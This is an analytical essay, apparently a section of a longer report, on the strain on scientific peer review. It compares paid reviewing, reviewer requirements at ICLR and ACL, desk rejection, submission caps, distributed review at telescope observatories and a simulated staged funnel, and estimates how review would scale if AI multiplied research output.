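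Authors or their funders could cover the cost of paying reviewers through publication charges, which many open-access journals collect after acceptance. The psychology journal run by the publisher Advances.in charges £1,950 and pays $100 (£75) per review, according to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026). It rejects about 60 percent of submissions. If it sent every submission to two reviewers, first-round reviews would cost £375 per published paper, or 19 percent of the charge. At £220 a review, they would cost £1,100, or 56 percent. The publisher has attracted more than 500 reviewers but published only 50 papers in four years. Its founder, Jonas Kunst, says the hard part is persuading authors to risk publishing in a journal without an established reputation.

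Reviewers received only £16,820 of the £50,000 to £60,000 spent on the *Biology Open* pilot. Another £5,815 paid lawyers to draft contracts, and most of the rest went on staff and software. A permanent scheme would spread the set-up costs over many more papers, and the PREreview group thought it would probably cost £500 to £1,000 per article.

At $250 each, the 21.8 million reviews that Aczel and colleagues estimated for 2020 would cost about $5.5 billion. In *Ending the Peer Review Crisis*, Pagliaro, Della Pina and Ciriminna (2026) argue that publishers should share their revenue with reviewers, and large commercial publishers could afford to share some of it. A volunteer-run journal that charges neither authors nor readers has no revenue to share, and would have to compete for reviewers with journals that pay.

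Publication charges also make authors whose papers are accepted pay for reviewing the rejected ones. A submission fee would charge all authors for the reviewing of their own papers. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the fee would discourage authors from submitting papers that are unlikely to be accepted. But it would also deter good authors who have no grant to cover it.

### Whether pay adds reviewing or only moves it

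Rohlfing (2026), in *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?*, admits that he would put a paid review first and perhaps delay or decline unpaid ones. A journal that pays can therefore get faster reviews, but journals that don't pay may wait longer or lose reviewers. If every journal paid, no review would have priority, and reviewers would have to take the extra hours from their research and teaching, which Rohlfing doubts they would do.

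Chetty and colleagues found that offering referees a $100 gift card at one journal did little to change how quickly they reviewed for other journals. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen if a whole field paid reviewers. Finding out would require counting all the reviews that researchers write, paid and unpaid, before and after several journals introduced fees.

Pay could even reduce the amount of careful reviewing if people who used to review out of duty came to treat it as a badly paid job. *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* (Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács, 2013) tested this idea with 136 students in Italy. One player, acting as an editor, chose how much money to invest with another, acting as an author. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the author chose how much to give back. In most versions, a third player, acting as a reviewer,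 rated how the author had behaved in an earlier round, and the next editor saw the rating before investing.

Authors gave back an average of 9 percent of their money when there were no reviewers, 24 percent with unpaid reviewers and 17 percent with reviewers who earned a fixed fee. Paid reviewers gave positive ratings to authors who returned a quarter of their money or less, while unpaid reviewers expected about a third. Squazzoni and colleagues conclude that material rewards can undermine the moral motives behind reviewing.

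The game differs greatly from reviewing for a journal. Rating a stranger's generosity takes seconds and no expertise, and the reviewers earned their fee whatever they wrote. Each version also used a single group of 27 or 28 students who kept playing together, so a few unusually generous people could have influenced everyone else. In the field, Chetty and colleagues found that referees who had received money were no slower after the payments stopped than others with the same deadline. Editors at *Critical Care Medicine* saw no difference in quality. Payment could still erode goodwill over many years, but there is little sign of this in the trials so far.

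Fees may also attract people who want to write as many reviews as possible, as the biologist Arne Traulsen warned in Times Higher Education during an earlier dispute over paid fast-track review. This worry is more serious now that a language model can draft a report in minutes. Someone who submits that draft earns the same £220 as a careful reviewer who spends six hours. LaLIST's *Rémunéré à l'examen par les pairs* (2026) describes a preprint that uncovered thousands of offers in a study of companies that pay researchers to review for journals. *Biology Open* can withhold its fee for poor reports, but this only works if the editor reads the paper closely enough to recognize when a fluent report is empty.

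Kunst argues that unpaid reviewing excludes scholars in poorer countries who cannot afford to work for free. A fixed fee is worth more where salaries are low. But editors would still choose whom to invite, and a working researcher who blogs at NeuroDojo (2025) expects them to keep favoring established people at established institutions. In that case, most of the money would go to the people editors already invite.

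*Reviewers in 2024* (Pines, 2025) reports that *Open Biology*, a different journal from *Biology Open*, rewards reviewers with tokens that reduce its publication charges. The journal doesn't need cash to do this, but the tokens are useful only to people who plan to publish there.

### Reviewing as a condition of submitting

Requiring authors to review is easier for a conference than for a journal, because everyone submits at the same time and many authors come back every year. An author may not send a journal another paper for a decade, and so has less to lose by refusing to review.

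For its 2027 meeting, ICLR requires every submission to have at least one author registered to review three or more papers. Anyone on three or more submissions must review at least six papers. To qualify as a reviewer, an author needs one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal. A paper with no qualified author is exempt, but ICLR limits how many exempt papers one person can submit. ICLR rejects a paper if it has a qualified author but nobody registers, and may reject the papers of prolific authors who don't finish their reviews.

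In September 2026, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which organizes language-processing conferences, went further by limiting the number of papers it reviews to the capacity available. Of the roughly 17,000 papers its reviewing service received in May, 38 percent came with no one to serve as a reviewer. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), each submission must name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair and who vouches that the paper is ready for a leading conference. One person can support at most two submissions, which means writing up to ten reviews. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ACL rejects the papers that lose without reviewing them.

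### When the rule keeps up with submissions

Suppose a share *s* of submissions bring a reviewer, who writes *q* reviews on behalf of each one, and every submission needs *r* reviews. There are enough reviews for everyone if

*s × q ≥ r*

This condition does not depend on the number of submissions, so a conference could double in size and still have enough reviews if the share of papers that bring a reviewer stayed the same.

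With 80 percent of submissions providing a reviewer, and each reviewer doing ICLR's minimum of three reviews, the rule guarantees at most 2.4 reviews per paper. ICLR obtained about 3.9 per paper in 2026, so the rest came from volunteers and from authors who did more than the minimum. The guaranteed number falls further when one person satisfies the rule for several papers. Someone with two submissions can meet the requirement for both with three reviews, and someone with 20 can do so with six, although any co-authors on three or more papers also owe six each. The rule did not prevent a shortage for ICLR 2027, whose papers averaged only 3.1 reviews by early November.

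ACL's limit of two papers per person closes that gap. The table shows the share of papers in ACL's lottery that could be reviewed if every submission needed three reviews.

| Submissions that bring a reviewer | 3 reviews written for each | 4 reviews | 5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | All | All |
| 62% (as in May 2026) | None | 54% | All |
| 40% | None | 22% | 44% |

If every reviewer had written the maximum of five reviews, ACL could just about have handled all of its May submissions. In practice, some people will serve as chairs instead and others will write fewer than five reviews, so the lottery will probably leave out some submissions.

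ACL's rule works less well when the same people write more papers, because reviewing capacity grows with the number of qualified people, not with their output. Suppose 9,000 qualified people each submit two papers and write ten reviews. Their 90,000 reviews are enough for 30,000 submissions at three per paper, and they submit only 18,000. If AI helped each of them write four papers instead, there would be 36,000 submissions and still only enough reviews for 30,000. Ten reviews already take each person 50 or 60 hours, at five or six hours per review, and there is more than one round of reviewing a year.

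### Reluctant reviewers and borrowed names

An author who reviews only to get a paper considered has little reason to review well. Organizers can easily see when a report is missing, but an area chair has to spend time judging whether a report is good. ICLR and ACL therefore aim their main penalties at reviewers who fail to submit reports. A reviewer who only wants to avoid those penalties can ask a language model for a report, and ICLR's chairs call delegation to AI a closely related challenge. The Pangram detector classified about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, though nobody has shown that authors who were required to review used AI more than volunteers did.

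ACL's penalties can also affect people who did nothing wrong. A reviewer who has an emergency must find a qualified replacement, or ACL rejects every paper the reviewer supports or has co-written. A student could have a year's work rejected because a co-author failed to send in a review.

Requiring a qualified author gives people without one a reason to add someone who contributed nothing to the paper. The ICLR chairs acknowledge that qualified researchers could offer such "gift authorships", and have asked anyone who learns of one to report it. ACL reduces the temptation by letting authors nominate a non-author, who must vouch for the paper. ACL may penalize or ban accounts that repeatedly endorse poor work. But a researcher who agrees to be nominated takes on up to five reviews per paper for somebody else's benefit. Most will do that only for people they know, so newcomers with few contacts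 will often end up in the lottery.

### Newcomers

The lottery selects papers regardless of quality, so a newcomer's excellent paper is as likely to lose as a poor one. ICLR's 2026 figures give a rough idea of what would happen if a conference refused all papers that come without a reviewer. About 2,900 such papers went to full review, and about 460 were accepted, half the acceptance rate of other papers. Refusing them all would have eliminated about 15 percent of ICLR's reviews and about 9 percent of its accepted papers.

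ACL considered giving each newcomer one free submission, but this would have changed little because most authors with unsupported papers in May had submitted only one paper. Established researchers can also fail to qualify, and the ICLR chairs expect their rules to constrain those from other disciplines whose publications are not on the list.

The lasting remedy is to turn newcomers into reviewers. ACL Rolling Review has broadened its criteria for reviewers and plans to match newcomers with mentors. It also proposes to certify people with experience as secondary reviewers, and to consider applications by hand from those with an equivalent record. *The Reviewer Academy of the Society of Critical Care Medicine*, by Alexander, Aslakson and colleagues, describes plans for a similar program in medicine to train a community of reliable reviewers.

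Training is unlikely to help reviewers catch many more errors, since the benefits of short training in the *BMJ* experiment faded within about six months. Certification could still help by giving editors the names of people they would not otherwise have trusted with a paper. Mentoring takes experts' time at first, but it may not take much. A mentor who spends two hours on each of a newcomer's first three reviews has time for about one fewer review of their own, and the newcomer can make up for it with their first solo review.

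## Triage, submission limits and review by fellow applicants

A conference that cannot increase its reviewing capacity can still decide which papers its reviewers spend time on. Most ways of doing this reduce the work of selecting papers, but few make it quicker to check whether a paper is correct.

### Rejecting papers early

Triage is a quick first sorting that decides which papers get a full review. Its most common form is desk rejection, in which an editor rejects a paper without sending it to reviewers. Aczel and colleagues assumed that editors reject 45 percent of submissions this way, and desk rejections are growing faster than submissions in Dahl's figures. Each desk rejection saves a journal two or three reviews, but the saving across science as a whole is smaller because the author may send the paper to another journal that does have it reviewed.

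Editors who only skim a paper sometimes reject a good one. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. Papers that editors had desk-rejected received fewer citations than papers rejected after review, so the editors' quick judgments were informative on average. But the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review. These rejections are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they may seem, because a journal that accepts few submissions would reject most future successes even if it chose at random. Authors may also have improved the papers before publishing them elsewhere.

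The AI conference AAAI sorts papers again after the first reviews. Each paper starts with two reviewers, plus an AI review for the 2026 meeting. Papers that do badly stop there, and the others get more reviewers. If half of the papers stop after two human reviews and the rest get two more, the average falls from four human reviews per paper to three.

Suppose a conference stops reviewing a paper only when both of its first reviewers recommend rejection, and the two judge independently. A weak paper that 80 percent of reviewers would reject then has a 64 percent chance of being stopped, while a better paper that 30 percent would reject has a 9 percent chance. Papers that continue get as much checking as before, so the conference saves effort only on papers it would probably have rejected anyway.

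### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors often know which of their papers is best. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that ICML would ask authors with several submissions to rank them. If the ranking differs widely from the reviewers' scores, the system alerts the area chair, who can look at the paper more closely.

An experiment at ICML 2023 used such rankings to adjust reviewers' scores. The method, called the Isotonic Mechanism, finds the scores closest to the originals that agree with the author's order. Suppose an author's three papers have average scores of 5, 7 and 4, and the author ranks them in that order, best first. The method gives the first two papers a 6 each and leaves the third at 4. Su, Zhang and colleagues, in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 submissions. The adjusted scores were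 better than the raw ones at estimating the average score a paper would get from many reviewers.

Those rankings had no effect on decisions, so authors had little reason to misreport them. If rankings counted, an author might put a student's paper first because the student needed a job. Self-ranking takes none of the reviewers' time, but it cannot compare papers by different people. It also does not verify anything, since an author who has overlooked an error will rank the paper as if it were sound.

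### Limits on submissions

ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions. People who have never published at one of its listed venues, and whose co-authors haven't either, may submit only one. If anyone is still over a limit at the deadline, the organizers desk-reject the excess papers at random. A student can therefore lose a paper because a senior co-author is on too many.

ICLR's program chairs say that 20 is not a reasonable number of papers for one person, but they set the limit that high to protect junior members of large groups, who may have no say in how many papers their supervisor joins. According to ICLR, fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and none had more than 20 accepted.

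A cap on each person puts only a loose ceiling on the total:

*maximum submissions = number of authors × cap / authors per paper*

If 50,000 people write papers in teams of five, a cap of 20 papers per author still allows 200,000 submissions, while a cap of two allows 20,000. ICLR's submissions more than doubled for 2027 despite its limits. A cap of 20 would matter more if AI made it normal for one person to write that many papers.

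ICML has acted against authors who split one project into many similar papers. An author's submissions on related topics must cite and discuss one another, and reviewers treat the others as prior work when judging each paper's novelty. According to Agarwal and colleagues, if a paper abuses the rules, the conference may desk-reject every submission by each of its authors, including those who knew nothing about the abuse. This gives heads of large groups a reason to read the papers that carry their names, which could save reviewers some work.

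The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted stricter rules for 2027. Its organizers worry that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Authors must post their papers publicly under their own names, and proofs must be detailed enough for readers to verify the main claims fully.

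Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that reviewers need not watch it, but may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. If no video arrives by the deadline, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn. A good talk is evidence that the author understands the argument, though people can also explain a flawed proof clearly.

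STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee considered 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable forecast for 2027, with many more possible without new rules. On November 3, the day after the deadline, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, and at least one author had reached the limit of five. The total may have fallen since, because authors had until November 16 to supply their videos.

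The program committee has 99 members. At three reports per paper, each member would have to write or delegate about 50 reports, up from the 24 needed for 800 papers. The rules may have kept submissions from rising further, but the number is still well above its old level.

### Applicants who judge one another

Astronomers have tried a more radical change. They compete for time on large telescopes by submitting short proposals, which panels of experts traditionally judged. Michael Merrifield, an astronomer, once had three weeks to assess 113 of them. At 20 minutes each, that would have taken 38 hours. With the mathematician Donald Saari, he proposed sharing the work among the applicants. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, describe seven steps:

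1. Applicants submit proposals by a deadline and name their subfield.
2. Each applicant receives *m* proposals by others in the same subfield.
3. Applicants declare conflicts of interest and get replacements for those proposals.
4. They put the proposals in the order in which they expect the whole community to rank them, whatever their own preferences.
5. They send in their lists. Anyone who misses the deadline loses their own proposal.
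6. The organizers combine the lists into one ranking.
7. Applicants whose lists were close to the combined ranking move a few places up it.

The organizers combine the lists using a version of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. A proposal gets *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for last. They then divide the proposal's total by *m*(*m* − 1), the highest possible total. If *m* is 5 and a proposal's five judges place it 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 4th and 5th, it gets 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 11 points out of 20, or 0.55.

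When applicants review each other's proposals, reviewing capacity grows with the number of applications, because each proposal commits its applicant to reviewing a set of others. Someone who submits three proposals has to review three sets, which also discourages people from submitting proposals they think are unlikely to succeed.

In a simulation with 100 applicants, having each judge review eight proposals was enough to reduce the error in a proposal's rank to about the uncertainty in a single judge's view. However, the simulation assumed very good judges, who could correctly order any two proposals more than ten places apart.

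### What happened at the observatories

The European Southern Observatory tested review by fellow applicants in 2018 alongside its normal panels. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. It had 172 participants, each with one proposal, and every proposal was assigned eight judges. All but five participants finished their reviews within the two weeks allowed.

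The team randomly divided each proposal's reviewers into groups of three and compared the groups' verdicts. When one group put a proposal in the top quarter, a second group did so about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Panels had shown the same level of agreement before their meetings. But the participants were volunteers and the results did not affect who got telescope time, so the trial could not show how applicants behave when they have something to gain.

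ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has since used distributed review in practice. From 2021 to 2025, applicants ranked 8,086 proposals in sets of ten, with ten reviewers for each proposal. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared the results with those of eight earlier rounds of panel review.

| | Panels, 2019 | Distributed review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,759 | 1,595 |
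| Reviewers | 158 | 1,106 |
| Reviews | 10,702 | 15,931 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 68 | 14 |

Distributed review did not reduce the total amount of reviewing. ALMA now gets about 50 percent more reviews, but far more people share them.

After ALMA adopted distributed review, in which applicants judge each other's proposals, the rankings favored much the same kinds of proposal as before. The most experienced applicants lost some of their advantage, but this had begun in 2019, when ALMA partly hid applicants' identities and had not yet changed who judged the proposals. ALMA started hiding identities fully at the same time as it adopted distributed review, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes.

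Individual judges often disagreed. About 26 percent of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank, compared with 41 percent expected if all ten judges ranked at random. Two judges who had seen the same pair of proposals put them in the same order only 56 to 57 percent of the time. Panel members agreed no more often than this before discussion. After discussion, they agreed on 63 to 71 percent of pairs, though agreement within a panel may not extend to other panels.

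If judges' opinions follow a normal distribution, agreement on 56.5 percent of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20 between two judges, close to the figures for grant reviewers and recent ICLR papers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten such judgments has a reliability of about 0.72. Combining many quick opinions therefore makes ALMA's ranking fairly dependable, even though each opinion is unreliable on its own.

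Reviewers also had to write comments. In a survey, 228 ALMA reviewers rated 54 percent of one another's reviews as high quality, 36 percent as adequate and 10 percent as low quality. Students' reviews scored about as well as those of senior researchers, but at the European Southern Observatory, applicants rarely found graduate students' comments very helpful. The ALMA reviewers in the survey saw only the comments on other people's proposals, which removed some of the resentment that a bad ranking can cause.

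### What an applicant gains by ranking rivals low

An applicant who judges competitors has a reason to rank the strongest ones last. At ALMA the possible gain is small, because even if a dishonest judge pushed all ten proposals in a set below their own, they would rise only ten places in a list of about 1,600. The judge must also rank some of the ten ahead of the others, which helps those competitors. The possible gain is larger in a field of 20 applicants, where a set of ten would include about half of the competition.

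The victim of a dishonest ranking can lose much more than the cheat gains. Moving a proposal from first to last on one of ten lists worsens its average rank by 0.9 places. By a rough calculation from the level of agreement among ALMA's reviewers, that could move a proposal from the top tenth of the field to just inside the top quarter. Only about one in seven proposals gets telescope time, so one hostile reviewer could keep an applicant from getting it. Organizers can reduce this danger by assigning sets of proposals at random within a subfield and ignoring the most extreme ranks.

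Merrifield and Saari's reward for matching the consensus is meant to make honesty pay. They score each judge by adding up the differences between the judge's ranks and the same proposals' order in the combined list:

*Q = 1 − (sum of the differences) / (m²/2, rounded down)*

A judge who matches the combined order exactly scores 1, and one who reverses it scores 0. In Merrifield and Saari's simulation, these scores separated competent judges from malicious ones fairly easily. Merrifield and Saari suggest rewarding scores above 0.6 and penalizing those below 0.3.

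Real judges would be much harder to tell apart. With sets of ten, someone who ranks at random scores 0.34 on average. At ALMA's level of agreement, an honest judge would average just under 0.5. Individual scores would typically vary by about 0.14 in either direction, so many careful judges would miss the reward and most careless ones would escape the penalty. The reward could also make the results more conservative, because a judge who likes an unusual proposal may expect others to dislike it.

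A more reliable safeguard is to divide applicants into two groups, give each group a fixed number of places and have each judge only the other group's proposals. Nobody's rankings can then affect their own chances, but the best proposals may not divide evenly between the groups. With ten places, five for each group, about one of the ten best proposals would be rejected on average, even if the judges made no mistakes. With 1,000 places, only about 13 of the 1,000 best would be rejected.

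### Why papers are harder than proposals

A telescope proposal describes work that hasn't been done yet, so judges have no results to verify. They decide whether the work is worth doing and looks feasible. They can read and rank ten short proposals in a day or two, whereas reviewing ten full papers at five hours each would take 50 hours.

A bad proposal that gets through wastes some telescope time, but a wrong paper can mislead readers for years. Merrifield and Saari acknowledge that judges who only rank proposals cannot present a "killer argument", such as that somebody did the same work in 1982. They suggest that experts check the successful proposals at the end. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) describes a 2014 trial at the observatory that gave judges a "fatal flaw" box to tick. ALMA lets judges change their rankings after seeing one another's comments, but they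 changed only 6.5 percent of the rankings.

Distributed review therefore addresses only selection. A journal or conference that used it for papers would still need someone to check the ones it chose.

### Summaries first, full reviews for finalists

In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov and colleagues propose such a combination and use a simulation to compare it with limits on submissions. Their "staged funnel" starts with an AI system that turns back the fifth of papers with the worst writing or basic reasoning errors. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper's problem, idea, claimed result and evidence, and the paper's authors correct the summary. One author of each submission serves as a reader. Readers rank summaries in sets of ten, and each summary appears in 20 sets. The top 30 percent of submissions become finalists and get three full reviews each.

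The model allows six minutes per summary and two hours per full review, so the average time per submission is

*0.8 × 20 × 0.1 hours + 0.3 × 3 × 2 hours = 3.4 hours*

Three full reviews of a paper take six hours, at two hours each. At the size of NeurIPS 2026, the staged funnel would need about 104,000 hours instead of 184,000. These totals exclude the time authors would spend correcting summaries, up to 15,000 hours. The relative saving would be larger if full reviews took longer than two hours, as most surveys of journal reviewers suggest. If each took five hours, the funnel would need 6.1 hours per submission instead of 15.

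The next table shows the simulated effects of different rules. "Best papers" are the top 3 percent of all papers written, including any that a submission limit keeps out.

| Rule | Papers submitted | Hours per paper written | Best papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 6.0 | 91% |
| ICLR's limit for new authors | 96.4% | 5.8 | 89% |
| Every paper needs an author with a past acceptance | 90.2% | 5.4 | 84% |
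| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 4.5 | 89% |
| Staged funnel | 100% | 3.4 | 99% |

ICLR's limit saves few hours in the simulation because it blocks few papers, and it doesn't improve selection because the blocked papers are about as good as the others. The second result depends on the doubtful assumption that newcomers are as able as everyone else and nobody submits low-effort work. At the real ICLR, the organizers desk-rejected a quarter of the papers that came without a qualified reviewer, and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. The limit may select better in practice than it does in the simulation, though it would still save few hours if it blocked few papers.

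### How far to trust the simulation

Arbuzov and colleagues calibrated the noise in ordinary reviews to the NeurIPS experiments. Three other noise values are not based on measurements: how accurately readers rank summaries, how well readers drawn from the submissions judge papers compared with today's reviewers, and how well the AI system screens papers. The main simulation gives each of these judgments the same noise as one full review today, but the team also tried less favorable values.

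| Assumption | Papers in the top 3–10% accepted | Accepted papers that a rerun would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Staged funnel as designed | 95.5% | 73% |
| Summary rankings twice as noisy | 90.5% | 65% |
| Summary rankings three times as noisy | 85.8% | 60% |
| AI screening eight times as noisy | 87.6% | 67% |
| Readers share some of their errors | 81.5% | 57% |
| All readers six times as noisy | 74.2% | 51% |
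| Today's system | 74% | 51% |

ALMA's applicants also rank short texts in sets of ten, so their rankings provide a rough outside check on the simulation. The correlation of 0.20 between judges implies about 1.6 times as much noise as the simulation assumes. If summaries of papers were equally hard to rank, the staged funnel would still do much better than today's system. But judges may learn less from six minutes with a summary than from reading a whole proposal, and an author can write a summary that makes a paper sound better than it is.

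Shared errors are a more serious threat, because 20 readers can't average them away. If every reader prefers fashionable topics, for example, the model counts that preference as quality. Nobody has tested the funnel's defenses against authors who rank rivals low or agree to favor one another. Authors whose papers are rejected before the final stage would get only an AI report and, if readers ranked their summary, its average rank. Without a written review from a person, they would have less help fixing the paper before submitting it elsewhere.

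One of the simulated improvements needs no new review system. If area chairs chose papers for talks and spotlights by average review score, a paper in the top 0.5 percent would get a talk or spotlight 66 percent of the time instead of 37 percent.

The funnel saves time by not examining the papers ranked below the finalists. Each finalist still gets three full reviews, so verifying a paper takes as long as before. But a conference could spend the 80,000 hours it saved on checking the papers it accepts. At NeurIPS that would add more than ten hours per accepted paper to the six that reviewers are assumed to spend now. For many papers, that would be enough time to run the code or work through a difficult proof.

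### Publishing first

The biology journal *eLife* also reduces the work of reviewing by no longer rejecting papers after review. Since 2023, its editors have chosen which submissions to send for review, and the journal then publishes each reviewed paper with the reviewers' reports and a short assessment of its importance and the strength of its evidence. Authors can then choose whether to revise the paper.

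Each paper at *eLife* takes as much checking as it would elsewhere, but reviewing effort is saved if authors don't need to start again at another journal. The paper in the earlier example, which takes eight readings at three journals, would take four at *eLife* if two reviewers each read the original and one revision. Reviewers' doubts also stay with the paper, whereas after an ordinary rejection the next journal's readers may never learn of them. Editors still have to select papers before review, when they know least about them.

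The main difficulty so far has been certification. Clarivate, which calculates journals' impact factors, decided in 2024 to stop giving *eLife* one because the journal publishes papers even when reviewers find the evidence inadequate. Many universities use impact factors to judge researchers, so an author who needs a job may still prefer a journal that gives a simple verdict, even if that means several more rounds of review.

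## How far human review could scale if AI multiplied research output

If AI multiplied the number of papers by ten, the world's researchers would have enough hours to review them all, but some narrow specialties would have too few people who understood the papers. How much further review could scale depends on how much of the work machines can take over and whether every paper needs a review.

### The worldwide total

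By the earlier estimate, reviewers wrote about 29 million reviews in 2025 and spent 175 million hours on them. The table below scales up those figures, assuming that reviews grow in proportion to papers and that a full-time researcher works 1,885 hours a year. The last column assumes the equivalent of 10 million full-time researchers worldwide. Hahnel's *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?* puts the number of active researchers at roughly 20 million, without giving a source, but many of them also teach or treat patients.

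| Papers | Reviews a year | Hours a year | Full-time jobs | Share of research time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's number | 29 million | 175 million | 93,000 | 0.9% |
| 2 times | 58 million | 350 million | 186,000 | 1.9% |
| 10 times | 290 million | 1.75 billion | 930,000 | 9.3% |
| 100 times | 2.9 billion | 17.5 billion | 9.3 million | 93% |

Reviewing ten times as many papers would take each full-time researcher just under half a day a week. Reviewing a hundred times as many would leave almost no time for research. Estimates of the hours spent reviewing in 2020 range from 42 million to 240 million, so reviewing ten times as many papers could take 3 to 17 percent of researchers' working time.

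Hahnel is much more pessimistic, and claims that reviewers could not keep up with a tenfold increase in publications even if every researcher with a PhD did nothing else. That increase would require 200 to 300 million reviews a year, but even 300 million reviews shared among 20 million researchers is 15 each, or about 90 hours of work a year.

If AI produced a century's worth of research in a decade, output would average ten times today's level. If submissions grew 20 percent a year, close to Elsevier's recent rate, they would reach ten times today's number in about 13 years. At the 33 percent growth that ScholarOne recorded in early 2026, they would take eight years.

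AI could also free some of the time needed for reviewing. In a survey of 637 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, respondents said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. If that held for all 10 million full-time researchers, they would gain about 3.3 billion hours a year, twice the extra reviewing time that a tenfold rise in papers would require. But the scientists mostly put the time back into research, which gives reviewers more to read. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 46 percent of those who saved time also spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

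Output is unlikely to grow evenly across fields. In the same survey, 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. In fields that rely on slow laboratory work, such as growing cells, that work may limit the number of papers before reviewer capacity does. Output will probably grow fastest in mathematics, computer science and the analysis of existing data.

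New people would also have to take on reviewing. The busiest 5 percent of biomedical reviewers already spend at least 13 percent of their research time on it. If their load rose tenfold, reviewing would take at least 130 percent of that time.

### One narrow specialty

An imaginary specialty shows why the worldwide total is misleading. Suppose it publishes 200 papers a year and has 100 people able and willing to review them. If there are 4.6 reviews for each published paper and each review takes six hours, each person spends 56 hours a year reviewing, about the same as the Austrian social scientists mentioned earlier.

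| Papers published a year | Total reviewing hours | Hours per reviewer | Share of a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,600 | 56 | 3% |
| 400 | 11,100 | 111 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 55,600 | 556 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 556,000 | 5,560 | 295% |

A tenfold increase would take 30 percent of each reviewer's working year, and few people would agree to that. The specialty would need 1,000 reviewers to keep the load at 56 hours a year each.

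Training new reviewers would take years. Suppose a newcomer needs five years, roughly the length of a doctorate, before an editor can rely on their judgment, and each reviewer trains one newcomer at a time. Even if nobody retired, the specialty would have 200 reviewers after five years, 400 after ten and 800 after 15. If the number of papers grew by 33 percent a year, it would reach ten times today's level after eight years. The specialty's 200 reviewers would then each face about 280 hours of reviewing a year. Researchers from neighboring fields could help with some papers, but they are less likely to know where the specialty's methods go wrong.

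Machine-learning conferences have recruited much faster than this. AAAI needed more than 28,000 committee members for its 2026 meeting, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Initial submissions roughly doubled, from about 15,000 to more than 30,000, so the committee grew faster than its workload. But reviewers take years to gain experience, and Biswas and colleagues warn that recruiting so widely can bring in less experienced ones.

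AI may also disrupt the training of future reviewers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people become experts by doing routine work, and that automating this work reduces the number of people who can later check what machines produce, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". For example, a student who has never cleaned a dataset may not notice mistakes in one that someone else has cleaned. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to speed up training through simulated practice, so AI could either increase or reduce the supply of reviewers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests that science students may need periods of work without AI agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided.

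### How much work machines would have to take over

Suppose reviewing a paper takes *h* hours of human time today, and machines take over all of it except a fraction *s*. People then spend *s* × *h* hours on each paper. If they have *C* hours in total, they can handle *C*/(*s* × *h*) papers instead of *C*/*h*, so

*largest possible increase in papers = 1/s*

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When part of a program must run in sequence, that part limits how much the program can gain from extra processors, however fast and cheap the machines become.

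| Human share *s* | Most papers a fixed workforce can handle | Human time for each six-hour review | Human time per published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's number | 3 hours | 14 hours |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 36 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 3.6 minutes | 17 minutes |

Fully automating one part of a review may not help much. If checking correctness takes four of the six hours a reviewer spends on a paper and machines take over all of it, each paper still takes two hours, so reviewers can handle at most three times as many.

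The human share also has to include time spent checking the AI's work. If AI does 80 percent of a review but an expert needs 30 percent of the original time to check it, *s* is 0.5, not 0.2. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. When a person reviews every output, the reviewing alone limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, which corresponds to an *s* of about 0.28.

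Better models shorten checking less than one might expect. In Lijo's model of a worker who checks AI output sensibly, checking time grows with the logarithm of the AI's error rate, so cutting errors from 10 percent to 1 percent saves the same amount of time as cutting them from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Once errors are rare enough, checking is no longer worthwhile and the worker stops. If reviewing works the same way, *s* could decline slowly for years and then drop suddenly.

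People who lack time to check results may stop checking them. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes three teams that got results from AI faster than they could evaluate them. Two reported that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". Three teams are too few to generalize from, but an overloaded reviewer would face the same temptation, and the review would look complete whether or not the reviewer had checked the work.

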